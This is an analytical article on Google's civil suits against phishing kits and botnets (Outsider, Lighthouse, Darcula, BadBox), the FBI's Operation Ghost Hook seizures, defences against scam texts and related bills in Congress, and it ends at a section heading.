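BadBox 2.0 was a botnet of more than ten million devices running Android's open-source software, many of them cheap TV boxes sold with the malware already installed. Google sued under RICO and the hacking law. The case began in secret, and Google obtained a restraining order on 30 May 2025 and a preliminary injunction on 27 June. Google did not announce the suit until 17 July, in *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

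The injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let Google serve the order on hosting firms with a request to block traffic, disable servers and supply their customers' contact details. It required the registries, which keep the master lists of domain names, to move the botnet's domains to a registrar of Google's choice within days. An infected TV box that contacts one of those domains for instructions then reaches a server Google controls. Google had to post a $75,000 bond to protect anyone the order wrongly harmed.

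Seven months after the injunction, the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BadBox, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). By then, the operators of Kimwolf, another botnet, had shared a screenshot that seemed to show they had broken into BadBox's control panel. If it was genuine, BadBox still had a valuable control panel. The screenshot also gave the journalist Brian Krebs, who runs the site, a better idea of who ran BadBox. The best public lead therefore came from criminals' boasting rather than the lawsuit, though Google may have learned things from its subpoenas that it did not disclose.

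Neither Google nor the FBI appears to have published a later count of infected devices, so it is unclear how much BadBox shrank. Taking over its domains would have cut off devices that relied on them, but it could not stop a factory from shipping more infected boxes.

### Lighthouse, the closest match

Google sued the sellers of the Lighthouse phishing kit on 12 November 2025, seven months before the Outsider suit. It used the same court and law firm in both cases, sued 25 Doe defendants in each, and divided the alleged enterprise into almost the same five groups. Lighthouse was the larger product, with more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations. Google sued under RICO, the Lanham Act and the hacking law, according to Decipher's *Google Wants to Snuff Out Lighthouse Phishing Kit* (2025).

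Google's figures for Lighthouse are as hard to reconcile as those for Outsider. The company referred to more than a million victims or targets worldwide, but estimated that thieves had stolen between 12 million and 115 million cards in the United States alone. If there were about a million victims, they lost an average of at least 12 cards each.

A day after the filing, Google announced that Lighthouse had shut down. It shared a message in which the sellers told customers that their cloud server "has been blocked due to malicious complaints", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit*. The message is good evidence of a real interruption, because sellers have no obvious reason to tell paying customers about an outage that didn't happen. The sellers also seemed to hope to restore the server.

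Two outside firms confirmed part of this in CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit*. The security firm Silent Push found that all the Lighthouse Telegram channels it followed had disappeared, but it could still see many live websites running the kit's code. Ford Merrill, who studies Chinese phishing groups at the security firm SecAlliance, confirmed that several domains linked to Lighthouse no longer worked. The sellers had lost their sales channels and at least one server, but some of their customers could apparently carry on.

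The court may have had little to do with this early success. Silent Push attributed the loss of the channels to violations of Telegram's own rules, and the sellers blamed complaints for the loss of their server. Google might have achieved both by complaining forcefully without suing, but the lawsuit probably made its complaints harder to ignore.

The court's contribution is clearer in the next two weeks. *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse* (Lee, 2025) covers a 25 November hearing before Judge Victor Marrero, who later granted the first order against Outsider. Google's lawyer told Marrero that 2 servers and 2,100 of some 2,500 domains were down. Registrars that received the restraining order had also supplied 340 email addresses. None of the defendants had replied, and Marrero granted the preliminary injunction at the hearing.

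The 84% takedown rate covers only the domains on Google's list. Silent Push's *Smishing Triad* found that the Smishing Triad, the wider network around Lighthouse, had about 25,000 domains online in any eight-day period in spring 2025. Google's list was a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because the Triad also used other kits and the counts are months apart. Many of the domains on the list would also soon have been out of use anyway.

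Lighthouse's customers were also used to losing domains. According to heise online, the kit's sellers watched public blacklists and told customers immediately when a site appeared there, so that they could move to a new one. If a domain costs $10, replacing all 2,100 would cost $21,000, spread over many customers. Losing the main server and the Telegram channels was probably much worse for the business.

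### Where Lighthouse's customers went

Nobody has published how many Lighthouse customers quit and how many switched to another kit, but they had many alternatives. Six months after the suit, the Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed a dozen Chinese-language phishing services that were still on sale and wrote of their "continued popularity". One of them, YYlaiyu, has offered more than 400 templates since November 2025, the month Lighthouse went offline.

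Some of Lighthouse's customers may also have moved to Outsider. Google's count of Outsider URLs starts on 14 November 2025, two days after it sued over Lighthouse, and Group-IB's count of pages starts in December. These may only be the dates when the companies started counting. Neither has published a figure for the preceding months, so there is no way to tell whether Outsider grew when Lighthouse disappeared.

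Some customers very probably switched to another kit. A scammer who had used Lighthouse to send fake toll texts still had a list of phone numbers and access to racks of phones. They needed only a new kit to continue, so they would have had little reason to stop.

Outsider does not seem to be Lighthouse under a new name, since Google dates Outsider's current version to July 2025, four months before the Lighthouse suit. Lighthouse's developers may have come back in some other form. Merrill predicted in an interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that they would probably delete their Telegram channels, disappear for a while and then rename or rebuild the service. The channels disappeared within days. The rest of the prediction is hard to check, because outsiders would not recognise a successful rebrand.

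### Darcula

On 17 December 2025, five weeks after the Lighthouse suit, Google sued the group behind Darcula. This kit tried to collect card details by sending texts that offered free versions of Google services such as YouTube Premium, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A fake YouTube offer harms Google more directly than a fake toll bill does, so Google's injury should be easier to prove.

Google alleged that the group stole nearly 900,000 card numbers in seven months, 40,000 of them from Americans. By that count, more than 95% of the cards belonged to non-Americans, so an order that only removed pages aimed at Americans would barely affect the business. To disrupt it, Google would have to disable the kit itself, wherever its servers were.

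There is little sign that it did so. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers still described Darcula as an active service. It is unclear what orders Google obtained in the case, and there seem to be no public figures for Darcula's victims after December 2025.

### Whether the Outsider suit was a first

Google described the Outsider case as its first against people who misused Gemini to scam American consumers. Security Boulevard's *Google Sues Chinese Threat Group Using Gemini AI in Phishing Scams* described it more broadly as Google's first suit against a threat group for using its AI technology.

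In 2023, Google sued scammers who were exploiting the name of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. In *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, Google accused them of running advertisements that urged people to "download" Bard, which ran in a web browser and needed no download. People who fell for the offer installed malware that broke into their social media accounts. Google had already filed about 300 takedown requests against the group, and wanted a court order that would let it disable the scammers' domains through American registrars.

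The Bard scammers exploited the chatbot's name and the excitement about AI, but they did not need to use the chatbot itself. The sellers of Outsider allegedly taught customers to have Gemini write their phishing pages. Google's claim is therefore correct if it refers to misuse of the model, but the Outsider case is not Google's first lawsuit about AI scams.

Google was also not the first AI company to sue over misuse of its models. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to others, with instructions for making images that the service prohibits. The service lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Decipher mentioned Microsoft's lawsuit as a precedent when Google sued over Lighthouse.

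AI was much more important in Microsoft's case than in the Outsider case, because the product that Microsoft's defendants offered was access to the model itself. A hacking claim also fit Microsoft's case more naturally, since the defendants allegedly gained access with other people's credentials.

Microsoft had more success identifying the defendants. By February 2025 it had named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also reported that members of the group began blaming one another after it seized their website. The evidence comes from Microsoft itself, but it suggests that a civil suit can sometimes identify people and damage the trust a criminal business depends on.

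### Whether such suits work

Supporters of these lawsuits usually argue that they make crime more expensive. Merrill told Krebs how this might work against Chinese phishing services, which hosted most of their sites on the networks of two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba. Google would first get a default judgment against the sellers. It could then take the judgment and a list of domains and servers to Tencent and Alibaba, and threaten to add the two companies to the case unless they shut down everything on the list. Merrill thought that consistent pressure might raise the phishers' costs and interrupt them more often, and that a suit could make it easier for American prosecutors to bring charges.

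Merrill presented the plan as a theory, and it has gaps. A default judgment against the sellers would not make their host liable, so Google would still have to show that the host had knowingly helped them. Tencent and Alibaba might give in anyway to stay out of a racketeering case. But Google named neither of them in the Outsider suit, and Tapetum Labs found some of Outsider's servers at Tencent. Either Google had not yet applied this pressure, or the pressure had failed to keep a very similar service off the same network.

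There is better support for the argument that a court order gives registrars legal cover to act against a customer. The 340 email addresses in the Lighthouse case show that registrars respond to an order, although phishers can easily use throwaway accounts. Heise online also lists smaller benefits. A judgment might help victims with insurance claims, and customers of the kit who are caught later could no longer argue that they thought it was legal.

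The main objection is that the defendants can start again. Google conceded in its Lighthouse complaint that the group could launch new phishing schemes "with little effort", Lee reported. Merrill didn't believe "for a minute" that the group would leave the business for good, because the money was too attractive. He guessed that tens of thousands of Chinese-speaking people worked in or around such services. By that estimate, the 25 defendants, whom nobody can find, are a small fraction of the people involved. None of Google's four earlier suits is publicly known to have led to an arrest.

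Deterrence is the least convincing argument for suing. Google wrote in 2023 that a successful order against the Bard scammers would serve as a deterrent. By June 2026 it was suing its third phishing service in seven months. There might have been more phishing services without the lawsuits, but nobody has shown that.

Google could test whether customers just moved to a competitor better than most companies could, because it runs one of the phone wallets into which thieves load stolen cards. It could publish how many cards thieves added to its wallet in the weeks before and after each court order. If the total fell after the Lighthouse injunction and stayed down, customers probably didn't just switch to another kit. A temporary drop would suggest that they did.

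Until somebody publishes such figures, it is reasonable to support the Outsider suit but doubt its effect, as Schneier did. His post on the suit gives no reasons, but *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (Schneier, 2025) described the earlier Badbox case as a private company "stepping into a regulatory void left by governments".

Even a short interruption may be worth the legal fees. By Google's count, Darcula's users stole about 4,200 card numbers a day. Taking Darcula offline for two weeks would have prevented the theft of roughly 59,000 card numbers if none of its users had another phishing kit ready, and half as many if half of them had switched to another kit on the first day.

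## The FBI seizures and what survived them

Google had a court order against Lighthouse and could send complaints to hosting firms. In the Outsider case, it also had help from the FBI, which can seize property under a warrant. The FBI announced Operation Ghost Hook on Friday 12 June 2026. Group-IB gives the date as 13 June, probably because it was already Saturday in Singapore, where the company is based.

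### What the FBI took

Reports differ on the most important seizure. CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware write that the FBI seized the domains of Outsider's core administration servers. Mascellino writes in two articles, including the one for Expert Insights, that it seized the servers themselves. Fox News' *FBI helps take down AI phishing ring* and ThaiCERT also refer to servers.

Whoever controls a domain decides which server its visitors reach. If the FBI seized only the domains, Outsider's servers kept running with all their data, and the developers could connect them to new domains. If it seized the servers, it got the data on them, and the developers lost anything they had not backed up. Tapetum Labs found some of the servers at Tencent. An American warrant has no force in a Chinese data centre, so the FBI probably got only the domains for those servers.

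Seizing domains can still be enough to stop a service. The Justice Department shut down LabHost by seizing four domains, all registered with an American company, that the service used to install fake websites and manage the thefts. Outsider's fake sites similarly depend on a control panel. Without it, a fake toll page might still load, but the driver's card number would not reach the operator, and the operator could not ask for the passcode. Subscribers whose panels relied on the seized domains therefore probably could not continue their thefts that day, at least until the developers gave them a new address.

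LabHost's developers had a harder time restarting because police in Britain and elsewhere arrested 37 people, including the service's original developer, in the same week of April 2024.

The Shopify storefront mattered less. ChenLun sold the kit through Telegram, and the developers could replace the storefront in an afternoon. According to SQ Magazine, the group used it to test the kit. SQ Magazine is a weak source, but the explanation makes sense because the developers needed a shop where they could try Outsider's Shopify plug-in. Expert Insights also lists a seized "test account", which they could replace just as quickly.

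The roughly $100,000 was in USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, according to Tom's Hardware. The company that issues USDT can freeze it in anyone's wallet, which makes it easier for governments to seize than Bitcoin. The money came from the wallets that received payments for the kit, so it was the sellers' income, not money subscribers had stolen from drivers. Even if victims' real losses were only a tenth of the FBI's estimate, it would repay about one dollar in every 1,900.

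The FBI also seized thousands of domains registered through US providers. A driver who taps an old link to one of them now sees an FBI notice instead of a fake toll bill, according to Expert Insights. Group-IB knew of about 10,000 Outsider domains, so the FBI could have seized anywhere from a fifth to most of them.

Many of these domains were probably no longer in use. In *The Package That Never Shipped*, Censys, a company that maps the internet, uses historical records of web addresses to track a different kit, which imitates the US Postal Service. It found 682 addresses on just seven servers. It says scammers intend each address they text to work for hours or perhaps a day before they move on to the next. If Outsider's subscribers worked the same way, losing last month's domains did them little harm. The seizure would have done more harm if it included domains they had bought but not yet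 used.

The Telegram bot may turn out to be the most valuable seizure. It took orders, so losing it interrupted sales. It also held customer data, which the FBI obtained. None of the reports describe this data in detail, but a bot that sells licences would normally need a record of each buyer's Telegram account and payments. Investigators can sometimes trace a cryptocurrency payment to an exchange that has checked the customer's passport. Some of Outsider's subscribers may also live in countries that would arrest them, which would make them easier to prosecute than developers in China.

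### The partners and Operation Riptide

The FBI named Google and Lumen's Black Lotus Labs as partners in Ghost Hook. Google probably contributed evidence it had already collected, while Lumen's role is less clear. Google's investigators had followed the Telegram channels and put many screenshots in its complaint. Its systems had also logged more than a million Outsider URLs, which would have helped the FBI list domains for a warrant. ThaiCERT says the FBI worked with the Justice Department to seize the domains under court orders. Google's own restraining order gave it a second way to reach domains that the FBI had missed.

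Lumen runs a large part of the internet's long-distance network. Its researchers can see which servers exchange data, and the company can block traffic to a server on its own network. Seeing those exchanges would help find a control server hidden behind Cloudflare, but it is unclear whether Black Lotus Labs used this method for Ghost Hook.

Ghost Hook was part of Operation Riptide, which the FBI had announced three days earlier. According to NTD's *FBI Announces Operation Riptide Aimed at Taking Down Cyber Criminals* (2026), Riptide implemented an executive order and a cyber strategy from President Trump. The Justice Department described the operation as a campaign against the people, infrastructure and financial networks behind cybercrime.

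Riptide lasted 60 days, Casiano (2026) reported for Fox News in *FBI wraps up cybercrime operation targeting global networks preying on Americans*. According to the summary above that story, Riptide targeted networks that stole over $20 billion. But in the full text, which George Magazine reprinted, $20 billion is the FBI's figure for what Americans lost to all cybercrime in a year. Riptide's cases accounted for an unknown part of that.

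The same article lists other results of the campaign, including the arrest of a member of a pro-Russian hacking group and the seizure of a cloud account used by subsidiaries of Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of helping scammers move money. It mentions only a "technical takedown" of Outsider. Brett Leatherman of the FBI told Fox that cybercriminals depend on "borders, anonymity, and rented infrastructure", and that Riptide took those advantages away. The FBI seized some of Outsider's rented infrastructure, but as far as the public record shows, its developers were still protected by borders and anonymity.

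### What the FBI did not take

The developers updated the kit constantly, so they must have had its source code, and they are unlikely to have kept their only copy on a server the FBI could seize. They could use a copy on a programmer's laptop, for example, to rebuild the service on a new host without rewriting the code.

It is less clear what the subscribers had. After the FBI's action, a subscriber who only had a login to the sellers' system would have had to wait for ChenLun to restore it, while one with a separate copy of the panel could have carried on alone. Nobody has published how many subscribers there were of each kind.

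The seizures also left in place most of what a text scam needs besides the website. The spammers still had their racks of phones and SIM cards, and the data brokers still had their lists of phone numbers. Thieves can keep using a stolen card, including one they have already loaded onto a phone, until the bank blocks or replaces it. It is unclear whether the FBI passed the 3.87 million card numbers to the banks that issued them. If it did, that may have prevented more theft than seizing the domains.

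### No known arrests

As of early December 2026, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have announced any arrests or charges over Outsider, or to have published ChenLun's real name. According to Tom's Hardware, Google conceded in June that the defendants were unlikely to be extradited from China.

The difficulty of extradition explains the lack of arrests better than the lack of charges. The Justice Department announced an indictment of three Russians and two companies in a case involving Media Land, a Russian hosting firm, although Russia does not extradite its citizens either. American prosecutors often charge people they can't reach, partly because those people may later travel to a country that would hand them over. Prosecutors normally need a name to bring charges, so the FBI may not have known ChenLun's real name. It is also possible that the FBI knew it and the charges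 are sealed, since prosecutors who hope to arrest a suspect abroad don't announce the charges beforehand.

Other phishing cases in 2026 did lead to arrests. In April, the FBI and the Indonesian police took down the infrastructure of a kit called W3LL and detained its alleged developer, identified only as G.L (The Hacker News, 2026). In September, an investigation by Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase led to arrests over EvilTokens, a kit for attacking Outlook email accounts, which was also sold on Telegram by its makers (Roberts, 2026). So selling on Telegram does not by itself protect a developer from arrest. The W3LL suspect was in a country whose police were willing to work with the FBI, which probably mattered more than any difference between the kits.

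### What Group-IB found afterwards

Group-IB published its findings on 3 September, according to Mascellino. The company reported more than 700 new Outsider pages within a month of Google's lawsuit. It was not one of the FBI's named partners, so it had no reason to defend the operation, but it sells tools for tracking phishing kits, and that business benefits if the threat persists.

Group-IB's team received the Singapore scam text in early July. One text isn't enough to estimate how many were being sent, but this one led to a fake site that still worked. An operator needs a working control panel to choose what the victim sees next. If the researchers saw this happen on the Singapore site, rather than inferring it from the code or ChenLun's old demonstrations, then someone was running a panel three weeks after the FBI seized the core servers or their domains. In that case, either the developers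 had restored the service by then or some panels had never depended on what the FBI seized.

ChenLun deleted the Telegram channel. Group-IB says this was to hide from law enforcement, which is a reasonable guess. Group-IB describes the main group as "suspended", so Telegram may have closed that one itself. The deletion made it harder for ChenLun to find new customers and for subscribers to find spammers and data brokers. It also made the business harder to watch. If ChenLun had reopened a private channel for the 230 or so existing customers, outsiders might well have missed it.

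### How far Outsider shrank

Group-IB describes the 700 as both pages and domains, so it is unclear which it counted. The earlier totals were about 100,000 pages and 10,000 domains, so 700 equals about 0.7% of the page total or 7% of the domain total.

The counts may also cover different periods. Group-IB counted the 100,000 pages from December 2025 to May 2026, but gives no start date for the 10,000 domains and no end date for the 700 domains, which it may have kept counting until it published in September. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

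| What the 700 are | Period of the earlier count | Before, per month | After, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, found in one month | Six months | 16,700 | 700 | Down 96% |
| Domains, found in one month | Six months | 1,670 | 700 | Down 58% |
| Domains, found by 3 September | Six months | 1,670 | 260 | Down 85% |
| Domains, found in one month | 11 months, since the July 2025 release | 910 | 700 | Down 23% |
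| Domains, found in one month | 35 months, since July 2023 | 290 | 700 | Up 145% |

If Group-IB took more than about 14 months to find the first 10,000 domains, then 700 in a month after the takedown would be no fall from the earlier monthly average. It is unlikely to have taken that long, because Group-IB recognises the kit by features of its code and Google dates the current version to July 2025, so most of the domains are probably less than a year old. Ten pages per domain would also be an odd ratio if the page and domain counts covered very different periods.

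The 96% figure is probably too high. Group-IB describes the 700 domains as "additional" to the earlier 10,000, so comparing those two numbers is more natural. A domain is also closer to one fake website than a page is, and sites are a primary measure in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. The best estimate from the published numbers is a fall of about 60% in new domains, but it depends on so many assumptions that it could easily be wrong by 20 or 30 percentage points.

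The FBI's seizures may not have caused the whole fall. Google's restraining order took effect at about the same time, carriers were blocking texts, and some subscribers may have stopped for a few weeks to see whether anyone would be arrested. Group-IB's method could also exaggerate the fall. If the developers changed the features it uses to recognise their pages, it would have missed new sites that were still collecting card details. But Group-IB may also have searched harder for Outsider after the kit became famous, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

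The first month is also hard to measure because some of the 700 domains may belong to people using up what they had already paid for. Someone who bought a monthly licence on 11 June would have expected service until about 11 July. The number of new domains should have dropped further in August if the sellers could not take new orders, or recovered if they had rebuilt the shop. Nobody seems to have published a count for August or any later month. Tapetum Labs released its research on 13 August, but ThreatCluster's summary gives only a five-month total, without separating the weeks after the takedown.

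Later counts from Group-IB would also need to be interpreted with care. In September the company published the features it uses to identify Outsider's pages, so that other firms could find them and have them removed. ChenLun could use the same report to change those features, and Group-IB's counts could then miss the altered pages.

### Where the customers could have gone

Subscribers who left Outsider had other phishing kits to choose from. In October 2026, Microsoft described three other Chinese-language kits, CoGUI, Haozi and Iron Man, and a marketplace called YAM Store that sold them along with hijacked cloud accounts. The kits and the marketplace accounted for more than a billion phishing emails and texts since January, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft maps Chinese phishing ring behind a billion lures* (2026). That is about 3.5 million a day, or roughly 20 times the number of Outsider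 texts that Google saw going to Android users in May. This comparison overstates the difference, because Microsoft counted three kits and included email, while Google counted only texts to Android phones.

The kits are not perfect substitutes either. Microsoft's figures, reported in *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem* (Kapko, 2026), concern attacks on organisations, more than 75,000 of them. A subscriber who sent fake toll texts to drivers might have preferred YYlaiyu or Darcula, both still on sale in May.

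Group-IB promised more analysis of Outsider's websites in a forthcoming study of the Smishing Triad, the network around Lighthouse, which is a small hint that these groups are close. If the same people use several kits, switching between them would be easy.

None of this proves that Outsider's customers switched services. No known successor kit uses Outsider's code under a new name, and no researcher seems to have tracked individual subscribers from one service to another. Microsoft's total starts in January, so it doesn't show whether use of the other kits rose after 12 June. Microsoft presumably has monthly figures that could show this. The FBI could check more directly by comparing the customer data from Outsider's bot with the Telegram accounts active in rival groups.

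On 14 October, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about cyber threats, announced that they had seized domains behind the alternative kits YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man under a federal court order (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Disrupts Chinese-Language Phishing Market Behind 1B+ Messages*). Customers who had moved to one of those kits in June would have had to look for a new supplier for the second time in four months.

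## Blocking scam texts, and the bills Google supports

Lawsuits and seizures target the people and servers behind a scam. But a driver loses money only if the text arrives, the fake page loads and the thief uses the card. The mobile carrier, the makers of the messaging app and the browser, and the driver's bank can each interrupt the scam, even if nobody finds ChenLun.

### What the carrier can read

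An ordinary SMS text crosses the carrier's network in readable form. The carrier can see the words, any link, the sender's number and how many similar messages that number has sent. It can block texts that contain a known phishing link, or cut off a SIM card that sends thousands of toll notices in an hour.

Many messages no longer travel this way. RCS, the newer standard that Google has promoted as a replacement for SMS, and Apple's iMessage send them over the internet. iMessage encrypts them so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, and RCS does the same when the apps at both ends support it. The carrier then sees only that the phone exchanged data with a server, so it has no link to compare with its blacklist. Apple and Google can't read the encrypted text in transit either, but they can see that an account is sending an unusual number of messages and close it.

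The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) raised the reported criminal misuse of RCS in a letter to Google a year before the Outsider suit. Neither Google nor the carriers have published how many of Outsider's texts were encrypted, so it is unclear how many the carriers could have blocked. In a statement under Google's blog post, AT&T said it blocks or labels "billions of robocalls and spam texts every month", but this doesn't resolve the question because it combines calls with texts and blocking with labelling.

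Yona recommends forwarding scam texts to 7726, which gives the carrier a readable copy even if the original was encrypted. Forwarding a text helps other people only if the scammer is still using the same link or number.

### Checks on the phone

A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so software on the phone can read encrypted messages that the carrier can't. Google's messaging app has had a scam detector since March 2025. It scans SMS, RCS and picture messages and warns the user if one looks like a scam, though the user can dismiss the warning, according to PYMNTS's *Google Expands AI Tools to Combat Evolving Scam Tactics*. Google says the processing stays on the phone, which matters for privacy because the detector also reads innocent conversations.

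Such software can't easily identify a scam toll text by its wording, because a genuine notice might look much the same. The link is a better clue, and the browser can check it no matter how the message arrived. Google's Safe Browsing does this by comparing addresses with a list of unsafe sites. Apple's Safari also uses Safe Browsing, so it protects many iPhone owners too. Google said that Safe Browsing warnings "significantly reduced traffic" to Outsider's sites, according to the Washington Examiner, but the newspaper gives no number.

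A list of bad addresses is always somewhat out of date because thousands of new URLs appear every day, and Outsider also tries to block the scanners that help compile it. Software inside the browser avoids this blocking because it can check the page that scammers have to show the victim. In October 2026, Google added Gemini-based scam detection to Chrome, as Gonzales (2026) reported in *Google Chrome Adds AI Scam Protection for More Than 1 Billion Users*. This was four months after the lawsuit, too late to protect Outsider's earlier victims.

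PYMNTS reports that Google's new protections in 2024 cut scams impersonating official sites in Google Search by more than 70%. That success has little to do with scam texts, because a driver who taps a link in a text reaches the fake site without using Search.

### Ten billion messages a month

Google wrote in its blog post that its messaging defences "intercept more than 10 billion malicious messages monthly". Android has more than three billion users, so this is roughly three messages per user a month. If the figure is right, Google's filters stop many malicious messages that people would otherwise have to recognise themselves.

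Google's total of blocked messages does not show what share of scam texts the filters catch, because Google would also have to estimate how many get through. If the filters missed 1%, about 100 million malicious messages would still arrive every month. The total can also rise without anyone being safer, because scammers are sending more or resending whatever Google blocks. Google doesn't say how many harmless messages it stopped by mistake.

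The figure may include calls as well as messages. In October 2025, Google gave the same number, more than 10 billion a month, for suspected malicious calls and messages combined. An article that Schneier quoted credits the 10 billion to Google's AI scam detection, but the blog post says "built-in messaging defenses" did the intercepting and mentions AI scam detection separately.

In May, Outsider's users sent Android phones about one text for every 1,850 messages that Google intercepts, so they would account for very little of the total. Some of those texts clearly got past the filters, since people reported them.

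Independent tests are more useful than a company's own count, but the clearest one is old and small. *Commercial Anti-Smishing Tools and Their Comparative Effectiveness Against Modern Threats* (Timko and Rahman, 2023) tested carriers, bulk-messaging services and filtering apps with a small set of real scam texts and harmless ones. The carriers blocked 25% to 35% of the scam texts and none of the harmless ones. The two apps that caught the most scams also blocked at least 85% of the harmless messages, which makes them useless to most people.

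That test came before Google's 2025 feature, and the more recent evidence is weaker. In 2025, Google published a YouGov survey of 5,000 phone users in the United States, India and Brazil. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report no scam texts in the previous week. But people can only report the scams they recognised, so anyone fooled by every scam text would count as having received none. Scammers may also target iPhone owners more often because they tend to have more money. A better test would send the same new scam texts to both kinds of phone and count how many arrive without a warning.

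### The bank's check

The bank sees the request to add a card to a new phone, but not the text or the fake page. It usually checks the request with a one-time passcode, which Outsider's operators were good at getting.

A bank could instead ask the customer to approve the new phone inside its own app, on a screen that names the device and explains what approval will do. Outsider could prompt victims for app approvals too, but a driver who expects to pay a $7 toll is more likely to notice that the request is about somebody else's phone. The bank could also limit spending for the first day or call the customer before a large purchase. Google and Apple, which run the wallets, can look for other signs of fraud, such as one phone that holds ten cards in ten names.

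These checks work against any phishing kit and don't depend on finding each new web address. But they annoy honest customers who have just bought a phone, and some customers don't use a banking app. A bank that already refunds most card fraud may prefer paying the refunds to dealing with the complaints.

### The seven bills

Google's blog post also announced support for seven bipartisan bills in Congress. Security Boulevard and Engadget's *Google sues Chinese scammers using Gemini AI for fraud* name four each, with some overlap. Between them, these articles and an announcement from one sponsor, Office of Rep. Josh Harder's *SCAMS* (2026), identify six:

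- The AI PLAN Act (H.R. 2152) would require the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments to report to Congress every year on financial crime committed with AI, including recommended laws and best practices. It has got furthest. A committee sent an amended version to the full House on 24 June 2026, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2026).
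- U.S. Congress' *Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act* (H.R. 5967) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, set up a task force on scams with the Justice Department. A subcommittee approved it on 1 September 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act*. Only one of the 13 co-sponsors listed there is a Republican, so its bipartisan support is thin.
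- U.S. Congress' *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act* (2025) would order a strategy that assesses the risks from scams, compares ways to prevent them and assigns roles to agencies. The FBI would lead the work. Congress.wiki's *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act of 2025* shows no progress on the House version (H.R. 6425) after its introduction on 4 December 2025.
- U.S. Congress' *Stop SCAMS Act* (2026) (H.R. 7215) would require the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to lead a government-wide effort against scams. It went to three House committees on 22 January 2026, the last action that Congress Docket's *Stop SCAMS Act* records.
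- The Stopping Cross-border Attacks and Manipulation Act (H.R. 5900) would direct US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations force, to set up a task force against foreign scam networks, according to the Office of Rep. Eugene Vindman (2025), in *Vindman, Baird Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from Foreign Scammers*. It went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 31 October 2025, and WTFVote's *SCAM Act* lists nothing later.
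- The STOP Scams Against Seniors Act is the least documented. A reader's comment under Schneier's post gives its numbers as H.R. 6426 and S. 4821 and mentions that it requires reports. It is unclear how far it has got.

It is unclear which bill is the seventh. The Washington Examiner's list includes a "SCAM Act", but that is also the short title of Vindman's bill, so the entry may refer to that bill. At least two other bills share the abbreviation. One of them, on the compounds where many scammers work, was among three bills Google endorsed in *A dual strategy* alongside its Lighthouse suit in November 2025. That bill could plausibly be the seventh, but Google may have counted only new endorsements.

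None of the six appears to have become law by early December 2026, though some of these trackers may lag behind Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### What the bills would have changed for Outsider

Five of the six bills would mostly produce reports, strategies or meetings. The Congressional Budget Office found that the AI PLAN Act contains no mandate for the private sector, so Google would not have to change Gemini, and banks would not have to change how they approve a new phone. The act's yearly report might lead to a law requiring such changes, but that could take several years.

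The task forces would organise cooperation, but Google, the FBI, Lumen and the carriers were already working together without them in June. Harder's office announced that the congressman's advocacy "led to" the crackdown, although the Stop SCAMS Act had not advanced since January. In the same announcement, the office wrongly described the FBI and other tech companies as joining Google's lawsuit.

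The government already has task forces. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026) describes a Scam Center Strike Force and other interagency groups, as well as the "significant barriers" that remain despite these efforts. CSIS's *Taking on Cyber Scams* describes a proposal for another task force, on payment scams, with members from banks, technology companies and victims' groups.

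The case for a national strategy is still reasonable. Griffin (2026), who told Congress about an Aspen Institute task force on scams, argued for coordinated prevention at every stage of a scam, to make the business "harder, riskier, and less profitable". Cooperation in one famous case doesn't help the victims of phishing kits that no large company has chosen to pursue. Under a national strategy, investigators could, for example, routinely send banks the stolen card numbers they find.

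The National Strategy Act might also have helped with the dispute over how much people lost to Outsider. It would have the government examine whether to maintain a single estimate of scams and the money lost to them, including unreported cases. A common method would have made Google and the FBI less likely to announce such different totals on the same day, though it would not have prevented any of the theft.

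Vindman's bill is the most likely to have made a direct difference. Cyber Command can break into foreign networks that an American warrant can't reach. It reportedly did so in 2020 against TrickBot, a botnet run by Russian-speaking criminals, who recovered quickly. Outsider's developers could probably have recovered too. A military operation against a large Chinese company's network, such as Tencent's, would also be a much more serious step than seizing a domain.

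It is also unclear whether Outsider would have been a priority. According to PolicyRisk, the task force would favour scams tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Google alleged that Outsider's sellers were in China, but published accounts of its complaint include no allegation that the Party was involved.

Other bills in Congress would put duties on companies or ban particular uses of AI, but most would not cover Outsider either. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would ban digitally impersonating an individual to defraud, but Outsider imitated toll agencies and companies. A third SCAM Act, from Senators Gallego and Moreno, would make social media companies do more to keep out fraudulent advertisers, whereas Outsider's customers mainly sent texts.

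Congress Docket's *A bill to prevent fraud enabled by artificial intelligence* describes a proposal that bears more directly on Google's own responsibility. It would cover anyone who gives "substantial assistance" to banned conduct and knows, or reasonably should know, about the violation. Fulfilling a single request for a plain web page would hardly meet that test, but a company that had watched the tutorials and then ignored accounts following them might be at greater risk of liability.

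### Who should pay

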